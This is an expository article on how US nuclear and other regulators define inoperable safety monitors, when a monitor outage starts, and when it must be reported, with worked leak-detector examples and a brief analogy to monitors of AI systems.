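# When a Failed Safety Monitor Must Be Reported: Brief and Lasting Outages in Regulated Industries

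## What happens when a safety monitor stops working

A safety monitor is equipment that detects a hazardous condition and alerts people or other equipment, but does not itself remove the hazard. Leak detectors, radiation monitors and control-room alarms are safety monitors, but a relief valve is not, because it releases the pressure itself. A plant can usually keep running when a monitor breaks, so regulators of nuclear power, the process industries (refineries, chemical plants, pipelines) and the power grid have to decide which outages an operator must report, how soon, and what the operator must do in the meantime. A similar question arises for AI monitors, the automated or human systems that review an AI model's inputs, outputs or actions for dangerous behaviour or misuse.

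### One detector, two outages

Suppose a leak detector in a room full of pipes loses power one afternoon, and a technician restores it ten minutes later. Some months afterwards it fails again and stays off for ten days. Nothing leaks during either outage, so an inspector who counted only leaks would have nothing to record. But during both outages the plant has lost a way of knowing whether the room is dry. The lack of an alarm is good evidence of a dry room only while the detector is working, and from the control room a failed detector can look the same as a working one that has found no leak.

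A ten-day outage is 1,440 times as long as a ten-minute one, but it is more than 1,440 times worse. Suppose, for illustration, that leaks in this room start at random about once in ten years, and that each one continues until the detector is working again. The chance that a leak starts during an outage of length T is roughly λT, where λ is the leak rate. That is about 1 in 526,000 for ten minutes and 1 in 365 for ten days, so the chance grows in proportion to the length of the outage. But a leak that starts during a long outage also goes unnoticed for longer, on average for half the outage. The expected time with an undetected leak is therefore about λT²/2, which is about two million times greater for ten days than for ten minutes.

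This calculation is valid only if the detector's failure is independent of the leak, which may not be true. An earthquake that cuts the detector's cable may also crack the pipe, in which case the ten minutes without a reading are when one is most needed. A rule based only on the length of the outage would not account for this.

### What a reporting rule has to settle

Any rule on failed monitors has to account for whether the plant needed the monitor at the time, whether the monitor had lost its function, how long the loss lasted, and whether anything stood in for it.

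Whether a monitor is needed depends on what the plant is doing. For example, a leak detector isn't needed while the pipe it monitors is drained. A US reactor's technical specifications, which are part of its licence, list the required equipment and what to do when it is inoperable.

A monitor is "inoperable" when it cannot perform the safety function that a rule or licence requires, even if it is switched on. A detector with a green status light and a clogged sensor is therefore inoperable. A monitor that misleads can be worse than one that has stopped working. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Immediate Notification Requirements of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors* (1983) gives the example of voids in instrument lines, which the operator must report if they cause a false reading that leads the operator to misunderstand the true state of the plant. A monitor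 can also lose only part of its function. This matters particularly for AI monitors, where the useful measure is coverage, the share of the activity that should be monitored that a monitor actually reviews.

A transient failure is a loss of monitoring that ends before the time limit in the applicable rule, and a sustained failure is one that lasts beyond it. A ten-minute outage is therefore transient under a one-hour limit but sustained under a five-minute limit. In US technical specifications the limit is the completion time, the time allowed for a required action such as restoring a failed monitor (older texts say "allowed outage time"). A limit on single outages does not account for repeated short ones. A detector that fails for an hour every day is out of service for about fifteen days over a year, longer than the ten-day failure above. The downtime fraction, the share of operating time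 in a period during which a monitor was not working, includes these repeated outages and is about 4 per cent in this example.

A temporary substitute for a failed monitor, such as manual sampling or a patrol, is called a compensatory measure. If a worker with a hand-held meter walks through the pipe room every hour of the ten-day outage, and the meter catches every leak, a leak goes unnoticed for half an hour on average instead of five days. The detector is still inoperable, but most of the danger is gone. How much a backup should count is disputed. When the NRC revised its rules in 2000, operators of boiling-water reactors wanted to stop reporting failures of one emergency cooling system, high-pressure coolant injection, whenever other systems could do its job. The NRC refused in *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000),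 which makes the loss of a system's function reportable even if another system could have performed it. But under the current text of the rule, eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, an operator need not phone in the failure of a single component as a loss of function if redundant equipment in the same system was available.

### Three kinds of report

A reportable event is one that the operator must by law report to the regulator within a stated time. The term replaced "reportable occurrence", which each American plant's technical specifications had defined separately. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements of 10 CFR Part 50, Sections 50.72 and 50.73* (1983) notified operators of the change and supplied model wording.

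An immediate notification reaches the regulator within hours of the event, usually by telephone. It allows people to send help, advise local authorities and answer a worried public, so a short call with incomplete facts is better than a full account a month later. The caller must say which provision the call falls under. In its 1983 rule, the NRC said that on many occasions an operator could not tell whether a call was legally required or a courtesy, so the agency had to guess how seriously the plant took the event.

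A later written report is meant to help people learn from the event. In the United States, a reactor operator (the "licensee") must now send a licensee event report within 60 days of discovering certain events. The NRC's *Licensee Event Report System* (1983), which set up the present system, describes the use of these reports in engineering studies, trend analysis, and the search for accident precursors, which are small events that might have grown into large ones. The deadline was then 30 days. The agency had considered 15, but many operators objected, and one commenter estimated that any deadline shorter than 30 days would add about 40 person-years of work a year across the industry. The NRC extended the deadline to 60 days in 2000, when operators argued that the extra time would let them finish their engineering evaluations first and leave them fewer reports to correct afterwards.

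Periodic summaries suit events whose number matters more than their details. One ten-minute detector failure hardly needs its own report, but forty in a month suggest a bad detector or bad maintenance, and a regulator can compare the monthly count with a limit. American reactors already had a monthly operating status report in 1983 that included reactor trips, which are sudden shutdowns triggered by a protection system or an operator.

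In 1980 Congress required reactor licences to include a duty to notify the NRC immediately of accidents that could release radioactive material beyond normal limits. A breach could be grounds for revoking the licence. The NRC's 1983 rule then made its whole list of telephone notifications a licence condition. The agency also uses written reports for performance indicators, which it tracks over three years, so operators have a reason to contest borderline cases. In the dispute over reporting coolant injection outages, they complained that these reports would unfairly damage their scores.

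### Too few reports, then too many

If a reporting threshold is too high or too vague, a serious loss can go unreported, but if it is too low, staff spend their time on trivial reports instead of looking for the serious ones. The US reactor rules were first written to address underreporting, and they soon produced too many trivial reports.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) telephone reporting rules date from the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Afterwards, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 80-06* (1980), every operating plant got a dedicated telephone line from its control room to the agency's operations centre, which rang as soon as someone picked up the receiver. The agency also sent operators bulletins and letters meant to ensure that they called within an hour whenever a reactor was not in a controlled or expected condition.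 But the letters had no legal force and did not specify which events counted, and operators several times did not call. So on 29 February 1980 the NRC issued a binding rule, with immediate effect and no prior public comment, that listed twelve types of event operators had to report by telephone within one hour.

The twelve kinds of event ranged from sabotage and breached safety limits to strikes by operating staff, any unplanned release of radioactivity, and any serious injury that sent someone to hospital. None explicitly covered the loss of monitoring equipment. Many commenters found the list vague or too broad, and by 1983 the NRC agreed that several categories of report were of no use to it. Operators were phoning to report workers with chest pains. They also had to call if the reading on a vent stack monitor rose by a few per cent, even with radiation 100,000 times below the permitted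 level, or if the security computer malfunctioned for a few minutes. The NRC decided it did not want reports of these brief computer faults, which are the closest case in the record to the ten-minute leak detector outage.

The same revision also required operators to call the agency within an hour of losing the plant monitors needed to assess an accident, even if no accident was under way. The agency reasoned that it might then be able to take some compensating measures of its own, and could work out what the loss would mean if an accident followed. The 1983 rule thus stopped requiring reports of a brief, minor outage and started requiring them for a grave one, but it distinguished the two by the importance of the lost function, not by a number of minutes.

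The NRC also sorted events by urgency. The most serious kept the one-hour deadline, which the NRC declined to shorten because it did not want to distract operators in the first critical minutes. Less urgent events had to be reported within four hours, which was still soon enough for people who had been on shift at the time to make the call. When an operator applying engineering judgement was in doubt, the policy was to report, accepting some unnecessary reports so that fewer events would go unreported.

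A low reporting threshold can do harm beyond wasting time. The draft rule would have covered any uncontrolled release that led to the evacuation of a building, and commenters warned that this could make staff reluctant to evacuate. The agency narrowed the rule to events that significantly hamper the people running the plant.

A large number of expected reports did not always persuade NRC to drop a requirement. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, counted reactor trips over one month and calculated that the new rule would require written reports on about 55 trips a month, or 660 a year. At 100 hours per report, these would take about 32 person-years of work. In the licensee event report rule, NRC disputed the 100-hour estimate and kept the requirement because trips often accompany significant disturbances in a plant.

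NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* lists minor changes to the requirements in 1992. The 2000 revision matched each reporting deadline to how soon the agency might need to act.

| Deadline | Typical events | What the report allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Declared emergencies; authorised departures from the technical specifications | Response to the most serious events |
| 4 hours | Unplanned trips of a running reactor; shutdowns that the technical specifications require; events that call for a news release | Partial activation of the NRC's response plan; answers to public concern |
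| 8 hours | Seriously degraded safety barriers; lost safety functions; major loss of the ability to assess an emergency | A special inspection or other action within about a day |
| 60 days | Events that need a written report | Study of trends and equipment reliability |

Most operators had wanted only three levels, with no four-hour level. North Carolina wanted to keep the four-hour limit for four kinds of event, including radioactive releases above set concentrations, because its radiation staff advise state officials and late reports could delay decisions on public health. The NRC kept the limit for only one of the four, events that involve a news release or a call to another government agency. It reasoned that a radioactive release large enough to need a prompt call would lead to a declared emergency anyway. Some commenters had raised the same worry about delay when the NRC (1994) proposed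 a four-hour limit in another reporting rule. They thought four hours was too long for events in which local authorities might have to protect people outside the site.

The 2000 revision relaxed the reporting rule for monitors by extending the deadline for calling in a major loss of the ability to assess an emergency from one hour to eight. The wording in force in July 2026 gives the loss of a "significant portion of control room indication" as an example, and one failed leak detector would hardly qualify. A single detector's failure is more likely to become reportable through the written system, which covers any operation or condition that the technical specifications prohibit. Whether ten days without the detector is such a condition depends on the detector's completion time and on what the operator did during the outage.

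These requirements may change again, since the agency proposed in September 2026 to update the reporting of non-emergency events (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). Most of the binding examples in the following sections are also American, perhaps partly because of how the US regulates reactors. The lawyer Tison Campbell, in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), calls the requirements for conventional reactor licences "prescriptive", and rules that name the equipment and set time limits in hours are easier to analyse than rules that set a general goal. This selection does not mean that other countries watch their monitors less closely.

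## Deciding that a monitor is inoperable and when the outage began

An operator cannot compare an outage with a time limit until someone has decided whether the monitor failed and when. Neither is obvious when the monitor has had nothing to detect, because it may have stopped working weeks before anyone tested it.

### What "operable" means

The NRC's standard technical specifications for Westinghouse reactors (2021), a template that plants adapt for their own licences, define equipment as operable when it is "capable of performing its specified safety function(s)". Any support equipment it needs for that function must also be able to do its part, including instrumentation, controls, electrical power, cooling and seal water, and lubrication. So if a radiation monitor draws air through a sampling pump and the pump seizes, the monitor is inoperable, even if its sensor and electronics still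 work. The electrical power may be "normal or emergency", so losing one of the two supplies does not necessarily make a monitor inoperable.

The word "safety" makes the current definition narrower than the model version that Darrell Eisenhut of the NRC sent operators in 1980, which referred only to a "specified function". Under the current wording, a detector that can no longer store old readings for the maintenance department is still operable, unless its safety function depends on those readings.

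Equipment is "capable" only if it would work in the conditions in which the plant would need it, even if those conditions have never occurred. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73*, usually called NUREG-1022, gives the example of an emergency diesel generator with a panel that has lacked earthquake restraints since the plant was built. The generator may start at every test, but it is inoperable because it could not do its job during and after an earthquake. By the same logic, a leak detector that has to work after an earthquake is inoperable if its cable would not survive one.

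The term "inoperable" applies only to equipment that the technical specifications control. One plant's technical requirements document, on file with the NRC, uses "functional" for everything else. So if the specifications control only one of two identical radiation monitors, the same fault in both would make only that one inoperable in the legal sense.

### A detector that runs but has drifted

Calibration affects operability because a monitor has to be accurate enough to do its job, although calibration is not on the list of support equipment. The NRC template defines several tests of a channel, which is the chain of devices from the sensor to the display or alarm. In a channel check, someone looks at the reading and compares it, where possible, with independent channels that measure the same thing. In a channel operational test, technicians inject a signal as close to the sensor as practical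 and confirm that the alarm responds at the right setting. In a channel calibration, they compare the channel's output with known values and adjust the channel until it is accurate enough.

A detector that has lost sensitivity can pass channel checks for months, because in a dry room both it and the healthy detector next to it read zero. A test that injects a signal may also miss the fault if the signal enters the channel after the sensor. Calibration is the test most likely to find the fault.

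The size of the drift determines whether the detector is inoperable. Suppose a plant's safety analysis assumes an alarm will sound by the time a leak reaches 10 litres a minute. The technical specifications treat the detector as inoperable if it alarms only above 9, and technicians have set it to alarm at 8.

| Detector reads low by | True leak when the alarm sounds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9 litres a minute | Degraded but operable |
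| 15% | 9.4 litres a minute | Inoperable, but early enough for the safety analysis |
| 30% | 11.4 litres a minute | Inoperable, and too late for the safety analysis |

In NUREG-1022, the NRC describes inoperable equipment as so degraded that nobody can reasonably expect it to perform. Equipment that is degraded but still operable does not have to be reported as a loss of safety function. Even drift past a limit may not be reportable on those grounds. In one example, an operator found that a steam-line pressure switch acted at 853 pounds per square inch, when the limit was 825 with a tolerance of 15. The drift was not reportable because the redundant switches still worked. It would have been reportable if it had indicated a general problem with that type of switch, which the plant also used in other safety systems.

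### The 2013 dispute over inoperable equipment that still works

When the NRC revised NUREG-1022, it disagreed with operators about cases like the detector that reads 15 per cent low. Utilities and industry groups sent 14 submissions on the October 2011 draft, and the NRC's *Event Reporting Guidelines* (2013), the notice announcing the final version, summarises their objections and the agency's replies. The dispute concerned events that could have prevented a system from fulfilling its safety function. If such a condition still exists when the operator discovers it, the operator must phone the NRC within eight hours and later send a written report.

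The industry argued that an operator may declare a system inoperable while it can still do everything the plant's safety analysis relies on. In the example above, the licence limit of 9 litres is 1 litre below the 10 litres in the analysis, and the drift has used up only part of that margin. Operators would then have to report a loss of safety function when no function was lost. The industry also said that this was a change in the NRC's position, and that the agency had not assessed the cost.

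The NRC replied that when a system covered by the rule unexpectedly becomes inoperable while the plant is required to have it, the system can no longer reasonably be expected to fulfil its safety function. The rule covers events that "could have" prevented that function, so an operator cannot avoid reporting by pointing out that the system might have worked. The agency denied that it had changed its position and kept the text, which took effect in July 2013.

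Under the final guidance, an operator reports a loss of function if the equipment was inoperable when the technical specifications required it, the cause was an error, failure or deficiency, and no redundant equipment in the same system was operable. Planned maintenance that takes a system out of service is therefore not reportable if the work follows approved procedures and uncovers no fault.

The length of the outage does not matter under this test. In one of the NRC's examples, technicians testing a reactor before its first startup put a switch in the wrong position. This disabled both sets of source range detectors, which count neutrons when a reactor is shut down or at very low power. An operator noticed, and the staff put the switch back immediately. The event was still reportable because, without the detectors, the system that shuts down the reactor might not have worked.

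Most leak detectors would probably fall outside this rule. The NRC accepted the industry's position on which systems the rule covers, although one NRC employee formally disagreed. The final text covers only safety-related equipment that the technical specifications require and that is meant to mitigate the accidents analysed in the plant's safety report. A detector that only alerts people often does not meet that description, but the source range detectors did because the shutdown function depended on them. For a monitor outside the rule, it matters more whether the monitor was inoperable for longer than the technical specifications allow.

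The industry was right that inoperable equipment can still work, as the 9.4-litre alarm shows. But the NRC's test is much easier to apply within eight hours, because control room staff already know whether they have declared a system inoperable and don't have to finish an engineering analysis first. An operator can also retract a report if a later review finds that the system was operable all along. That option would not help in the 9.4-litre case, because the detector was outside its licence limit and therefore inoperable whatever the analysis shows. However, the test gives an operator with a borderline fault a reason to call the equipment degraded instead of inoperable.

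The guidance may change. In the *Proposed Rule* of 2024, NRC staff asked the commissioners to approve dropping some non-emergency reports, including those that do not require prompt action. According to the NRC's cost analysis, that plan also included updating NUREG-1022. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the planned date of the final rule for the broader proposal of September 2026.

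### When the outage starts

A failed test shows that a monitor is not working, but not when it stopped. Under the NRC's standard technical specifications, the completion time normally starts when the operator discovers the problem, since nobody can repair a fault they don't know about. The duty to send a licensee event report depends instead on how long the fault existed. According to the NRC, an operator must report a fault that lasted longer than the technical specifications allow, even if staff found it only afterwards and fixed it at once, within the completion time.

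Often nobody knows when a fault began, so NUREG-1022 sets a default. If the operator tested the equipment on time, the fault is presumed to have begun when the test found it, unless there is "firm evidence" that it began earlier. That evidence might come from the equipment's history or the cause of the failure. If the test was late, the fault is presumed to have begun when the test was due, again unless firm evidence points to another time. The NRC aims to avoid reports of routine faults that timely tests find and operators then correct. A late test needs no report if the equipment passes it.

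In an example from the handbook, an operator carried out a 30-day test on time and found a standby component inoperable. The technical specifications allowed 7 days to restore it and another 8 hours to shut down the plant, or 176 hours in total. A review found that workers had assembled the component wrongly during maintenance 30 days earlier, and that the test after the maintenance had not been good enough to reveal the mistake. This was firm evidence that the component had been inoperable for the full 30 days, or 720 hours. The operator had to report the outage because it had exceeded the limit by 544 hours. Without that evidence, the outage would have been counted from the 30-day test, and the operator would not have had to report it if the component was repaired within the permitted time.

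Now suppose nobody knows when the fault began, but the operator ran the test ten days after the last permitted date. The presumed outage is already 240 hours long when the test finds the fault, so a report is due. If the test was only five days late, the presumed outage is 120 hours and the operator has 56 hours left before the fault becomes reportable.

Evidence of when an outage began can be firm even without a record of the moment of failure. When several safety valves turn out to have the same fault, the NRC treats this as a sign that the fault may have developed over time and expects the operator to investigate. The same reasoning would apply to five leak detectors of one model that had all lost sensitivity, since they are unlikely to have all done so on the day of the test.

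Slow analysis doesn't postpone the start of the outage either. In another of the handbook's examples, an operator sends a sample from a control-room air filter to a laboratory on day 1. On day 20, the operator learns that the filter does not meet the standard and declares the filter system inoperable. The fault has by then existed for at least 20 days, well over the permitted 7 days and 6 hours. In general, operators must report an event discovered up to three years after it occurred.

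The nuclear industry has its own rule for when to start timing outages of emergency equipment, such as the monitors that staff would use to estimate a radioactive release. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Reportable Action Levels for Loss of Emergency Preparedness Capabilities* (2013), a draft of the guide known as NEI 13-01, counts an outage from when the operator deliberately takes equipment out of service. It counts other outages from the time of failure, if known, and otherwise from discovery. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72(b)(3)(xiii)* (2014) endorses a revised version of the guide and likewise counts the time for planned maintenance from the start of the work.

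Air pollution law relies more on when a fault is discovered. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's regulation 40 CFR 63.8(c), a continuous monitor of hazardous air pollutants is "out of control" if, for example, its calibration drift exceeds twice the specified limit or it fails an accuracy audit. The out-of-control period starts in the hour of the check that reveals the problem. It ends in the hour after the operator has corrected the problem and shown that the monitor is back within its limits. The operator cannot use readings from that period in emissions averages or count them towards the required amount of data. Readings from the hours before the failed check are outside the period, even though the monitor may already have been drifting.

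Suppose a test on 21 June finds that a monitor has lost sensitivity. The table shows when the outage would begin under each rule, setting aside whether that rule would cover this monitor.

| Start rule | Test on time, cause unknown | Test on time, records show a wrong part fitted on 10 June | Test due by 15 June, cause unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time for repair | 21 June | 21 June | 21 June |
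| NRC written report | 21 June | 10 June | 15 June |
| NEI 13-01 draft | 21 June | 10 June | 21 June |
| 40 CFR 63.8(c) | 21 June | 21 June | 21 June |

### How long a fault can stay hidden

The interval between tests limits how long a fault can go unnoticed, provided that the test can detect it. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any time between tests, it stays hidden for half the interval on average. That is 6 hours for a check made every 12 hours, 15 days for a test every 30 days and six months for a yearly calibration. The NRC's template lets operators extend most test intervals by 25 per cent, which raises the longest a fault can stay hidden to 15 hours, 37.5 days and 15 months.

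An outage can go unnoticed for longer than the rules allow for repair and shutdown. In the 30-day example, a fault that began at a random time would go unnoticed for 15 days on average, about twice the 7 days and 8 hours allowed. About 76 per cent of such faults would already be older than that limit when the test found them. If operators always knew when a fault began, they would have to report at least three-quarters of the faults found this way. Under the presumption for timely tests, they report a fault only if firm evidence shows that it began earlier or the repair takes too long.

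The downtime fraction also depends heavily on the test interval. A detector that fails silently about once every ten years is out of service and unnoticed about 0.4 per cent of the time if technicians test it every 30 days, and about 5 per cent if they test it yearly.

These averages assume that faults begin at random times, so they underestimate how long faults introduced by maintenance last. The wrongly assembled component was inoperable from the start of the interval, so its fault stayed hidden for 30 days instead of 15. The calculation must also use the interval of a test that can detect the fault. A detector in a dry room reads zero whether or not it has lost its sensitivity, so a 12-hour channel check does not limit the length of that outage. The relevant interval is the time between calibrations.

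### What a discovery-based clock rewards

If an outage counts only from its discovery, an operator gains no compliance benefit from finding a fault sooner. Suppose a detector fails on day 2 of a 30-day test interval. An extra test on day 5 would start the time allowed for repair and might force a shutdown. If the operator waits for the scheduled test instead, the plant runs for another 25 days without a working detector in the room, yet the operator records no outage and misses no deadline during that time.

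The presumption for late tests stops operators from gaining more time by postponing a required test. It does not encourage them to test more often than required, so the regulator has to set a suitable interval. The emissions rule requires a drift check at least once a day on monitors that measure pollutants directly. A fault that the check can detect then stays hidden for about 12 hours on average, so starting the out-of-control period only at discovery matters much less.

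Counting from the actual failure would reward frequent testing, because the operator would find faults while they were still within the permitted time. But more testing is not always better, because tests and maintenance can disable equipment, as with the source range detectors and the wrongly assembled component. Under the firm-evidence exception, an operator who investigates a failed monitor thoroughly may find that it had been out of service for weeks and have to report it, while one who replaces it without asking why it failed may not. A continuous record of the monitor's signal would make the start of some failures easier to establish, but it would also give operators more faults to report.

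## How long a reactor may run with a leak detector out of service

How long an operator has to repair a failed monitor depends on which monitor it is and what else still works. For US pressurised-water reactors, one specification sets the limits for different combinations of failed coolant leak detectors. It allows the plant to run indefinitely without its least important detector, but requires a shutdown within hours if none of the detectors works.

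### Why reactors monitor coolant leaks

In a pressurised-water reactor, water at high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators. A little of it always escapes through pump seals and valve packing, and the plant pipes this "identified" leakage to tanks where staff can measure it. All other leakage is "unidentified", and it may come from a crack through the wall of a pipe or of the reactor vessel. Regulatory Guide 1.45, issued in 1973 by the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, says that some cracks grow so slowly that the operator has ample time for an orderly shutdown after the leak appears, but that others, such as those from corrosion in stressed stainless steel, call for rapid detection and probably a shutdown.

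Leaked water collects in a sump at the bottom of the containment building, where a sump monitor measures the water level or the pumps' discharge flow. Leaked coolant also releases radioactive particles and gas into the air, and a radioactivity monitor can detect a leak by measuring either one. Some of the water evaporates and then condenses on the building's air coolers, and a condensate monitor measures how fast it runs off.

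The guide recommends at least three detection methods, each able to detect a leak of one US gallon (3.8 litres) a minute in less than an hour. One should monitor the sump, another should monitor particulate radioactivity, and the third can monitor either condensate flow or gaseous radioactivity. It also recommends having enough methods to keep monitoring effective while some detectors are inoperable.

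A sump monitor measures water directly, but staff have to convert a radioactivity monitor's reading into a leak rate, and the conversion depends on how radioactive the coolant is. In a new reactor's first weeks, the coolant has so little radioactivity that a radioactivity monitor may miss a very small leak.

Even a full set of working detectors can miss leaks that matter. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, small cracks in the control rod drive nozzles leaked for so long that boric acid from the coolant badly corroded the steel head of the reactor vessel. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Draft Final Revision 1 to Regulatory Guide 1.45* (2008), a letter from the NRC's technical advisers, describes the research that followed, which found that more than half of the leaks plants had reported were smaller than 0.01 gallons a minute, a hundredth of the rate in the guide. Staff had found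 these leaks by eye. The limits on unidentified leakage left a large safety margin for pipes but perhaps too little for parts such as the nozzles. The NRC revised the guide in response, but its staff planned to apply the revision only to new plants.

### What specification 3.4.15 allows

Specification 3.4.15 in the NRC's template for Westinghouse reactors requires one sump monitor and one radioactivity monitor, which may measure either gas or particles. Some plants' licences also include the template's optional requirement for a condensate monitor. The specification applies when the reactor is running, starting up, or shut down but still hot.

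| Inoperable | Substitute check | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sump monitor | Water inventory balance every 24 hours | 30 days |
| Radioactivity monitor | Air samples or an inventory balance every 24 hours | 30 days, or no limit if the condensate monitor works |
| Condensate monitor | Channel check of the radioactivity monitor every 8 hours, or an inventory balance every 24 hours | No limit |
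| Sump and condensate monitors, with only a gaseous radioactivity monitor working | Air samples every 12 hours | 7 days to restore either |
| Radioactivity and condensate monitors | The checks for each monitor, as above | 30 days to restore either |
| All required monitors | None | None; the plant must start shutting down |

In a water inventory balance, staff compare the water that has entered and left the cooling system with the change in the amount the system holds, and count the difference as leakage. A leak of one gallon a minute loses 1,440 gallons a day. Temperature changes also alter the water's volume, and the operator need not do the balance until the reactor has been steady for 12 hours.

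Plants do this balance every 72 hours when all their detectors work. When the sump monitor fails, they do it every 24 hours, which cuts the longest time a leak could go unnoticed by this method from three days to one. That is still much slower than the one-hour response in Regulatory Guide 1.45. Whether a slower check is good enough depends on how fast the leak could grow, and the same question arises for every compensatory measure.

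A plant can be in several of these conditions at once, and the operator must then meet the requirements of each. Suppose the sump monitor fails on 1 June and the condensate monitor on 10 June, leaving only a gaseous monitor. The operator must restore one of the two failed monitors by 17 June. If technicians repair the condensate monitor on 14 June, the seven-day limit no longer applies, but the operator must still restore the sump monitor by 1 July.

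If the operator misses a deadline, the reactor must be in hot standby within 6 hours, with the nuclear reaction stopped but the system still hot. It must reach hot shutdown, a cooler state, within 12 hours of the missed deadline. If all the required monitors are inoperable, a general shutdown rule applies at once, and the reactor must reach hot standby within 7 hours.

Thirty days is long compared with the limits for other equipment in the same template. An operator has 72 hours to repair an inoperable train of the emergency core cooling system, 24 hours to repair most faults in an accumulator (a tank that injects water if pressure falls), and one hour to restore the containment. The NRC's *Changes Related to LCO 3.4.9, RCS Leakage Detection Instrumentation* (2014) explains that the analysis of each accident assumes the necessary equipment is available when the accident starts, so the plant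 should spend as little time as possible without it. A leak detector would help before the accident, by giving the operator a chance to prevent it.

### The seven-day limit for plants relying on a gaseous monitor

The seven-day limit came from a proposal called TSTF-513. The Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group, drafts changes to the templates, and plants can adopt them once the NRC has approved them. This proposal responded to improvements in nuclear fuel that had made radioactivity monitors less useful, even when they worked properly. Better fuel rods leak less radioactive material into the coolant, so a coolant leak releases less radioactivity into the air. The NRC explained that the monitors, particularly gaseous ones, might therefore no longer detect an increase in leakage promptly.

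The change limited how long a plant could rely on a gaseous monitor alone, but kept gaseous monitors on the list of acceptable detectors. As a result, the time allowed to repair a failed sump monitor depends on which other monitor is working. In a plant with no condensate monitor, the operator has 30 days if a particulate monitor is working, but seven days if the only working monitor is gaseous.

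The proposal originally included a second change that would have relaxed the rules. The NRC's *Notice of Opportunity for Public Comment on the Proposed Model Safety Evaluation* (2009) described a version that gave operators who had lost all their detectors 72 hours to restore at least one, provided they took an air sample and did an inventory balance every six hours. The notice argued that these checks could detect leaks about as small as the detectors could, and that a significant leak was unlikely in such a short time. It also noted that an immediate shutdown would put the plant through a large temperature change without leak monitoring.

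That last argument has some force, because temperature changes stress pipes, and a shutdown without detectors causes this stress when staff are least able to notice a new leak. But a check every six hours can find a leak much later than a detector that responds within one hour. The NRC's *Notice of Availability of the Models for Plant-Specific Adoption of Technical Specifications* (2011) announced a version of TSTF-513 revised after public comments and a formal non-concurrence (a recorded disagreement by NRC staff). The current template includes the seven-day limit but not the 72-hour allowance, so a plant that loses every required detector must still begin shutting down immediately.

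### When the outage becomes reportable

Under 10 CFR 50.73(a)(2)(i)(B), which covers conditions that the technical specifications prohibit, a plant must file a licensee event report for an inoperable leak detector only if the outage lasts longer than the time allowed for repair plus the time allowed for shutdown. In its examples, the NRC counts only the time allowed to reach hot standby as shutdown time. For a sump monitor in a plant with a working particulate monitor, the total is 30 days and 6 hours.

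Suppose first that staff notice as soon as the sump monitor fails, do an inventory balance every day, and repair the monitor on day 5. The plant has used a sixth of the permitted time and does not have to file a report under this rule.

If the repair takes until day 29 instead, the outage is nearly six times as long, but the operator has still complied with the specification throughout. The plant has run for four weeks with less leak detection than its licence normally requires. A regulator who reads only event reports would not learn of either outage.

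If the monitor is still broken after 30 days, the operator has to start shutting the reactor down. The operator must report by telephone within four hours of starting any shutdown that the specifications require, and must also submit a written report if the reactor reaches hot standby. If technicians repair the monitor before then, say three hours into the shutdown, the operator can cancel the shutdown and only has to make the call.

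In the third case, staff discover that the sump monitor has been inoperable for 40 days. A maintenance record might show that someone disconnected a cable at the start of that period, which would be firm evidence of when the outage began. The outage has lasted 960 hours, 234 more than the specification permits, so the operator must send a written report within 60 days of the discovery.

This outage was also more dangerous than its length suggests. Because nobody knew about the fault, staff would have done only the routine inventory balances, about 13 in 40 days, instead of one a day. Yet the telephone notification requirements include no equivalent of the rule on prohibited conditions, so the NRC might first hear of the fault on day 100. The completion time normally starts at discovery, so the plant would not have to shut down then either, and could keep running until day 70 if the repair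 needed a new part.

A hidden failure can also turn routine maintenance into a much more serious event. Suppose the plant has no condensate monitor, and during those 40 days technicians took the radioactivity monitor out of service for a 10-hour repair. They believed the sump monitor was working, but it had failed, so none of the plant's required leak detectors was working during the repair. The permitted time for that condition is 7 hours, so those 10 hours are reportable too, even though they made up only 1 per cent of the sump monitor's outage.

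A sump monitor could stay broken for far longer than 40 days. Specification 3.4.15 lists only one test for it, a calibration every 18 months by default, or 22.5 months with the usual extension. Unless someone notices an odd reading, a fault would stay hidden for nine months on average. The radioactivity monitor is checked more often, with a channel check every 12 hours and an operational test every 92 days.

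### Could a risk calculation set the limit?

Regulatory Guide 1.177, the NRC's guide to using risk analysis for changes to technical specifications, offers another way to set a completion time. Analysts estimate a plant's core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that would seriously damage the fuel, from a model of how equipment can fail in combination. They calculate it once with the equipment working normally and once with it out of service. The added risk of an outage is then

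added risk = increase in core-damage frequency × length of the outage.

Suppose that losing a pump raises the core-damage frequency by 1 in 100,000 per year, and that the regulator will accept an added risk of 1 in a million from one outage. Dividing the accepted risk by the increase in frequency gives a limit of 0.1 year, or about 36 days. If losing the pump raised the frequency ten times as much, the limit would be less than four days.

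The NRC's template already lets plants calculate the completion time for some equipment from risk. For an emergency cooling train, a plant can adopt a programme that does this instead of always using 72 hours. Specification 3.4.15 has no such option. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal that would, among many other changes, make more use of risk-informed alternatives to prescriptive requirements.

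The leak-detector limits seem to be based on engineering judgement. In its 2009 notice, the NRC defended the proposed times by citing frequent substitute checks and the low probability of a significant leak, but it did not calculate that probability. It also argued that seven days was safer than the longer time operators had before, which is true but would also be true of five or ten days.

The evidence on the 30-day limit is less direct. It is a round number, and it applies to both the sump monitor and the radioactivity monitor, although a risk calculation would probably give a different answer for each. If the limit did come from the formula, with an accepted risk of 1 in a million, losing the detector would have to raise the core-damage frequency by about 1.2 in 100,000 per year. The seven-day limit would imply an increase of about 5.2 in 100,000 per year.

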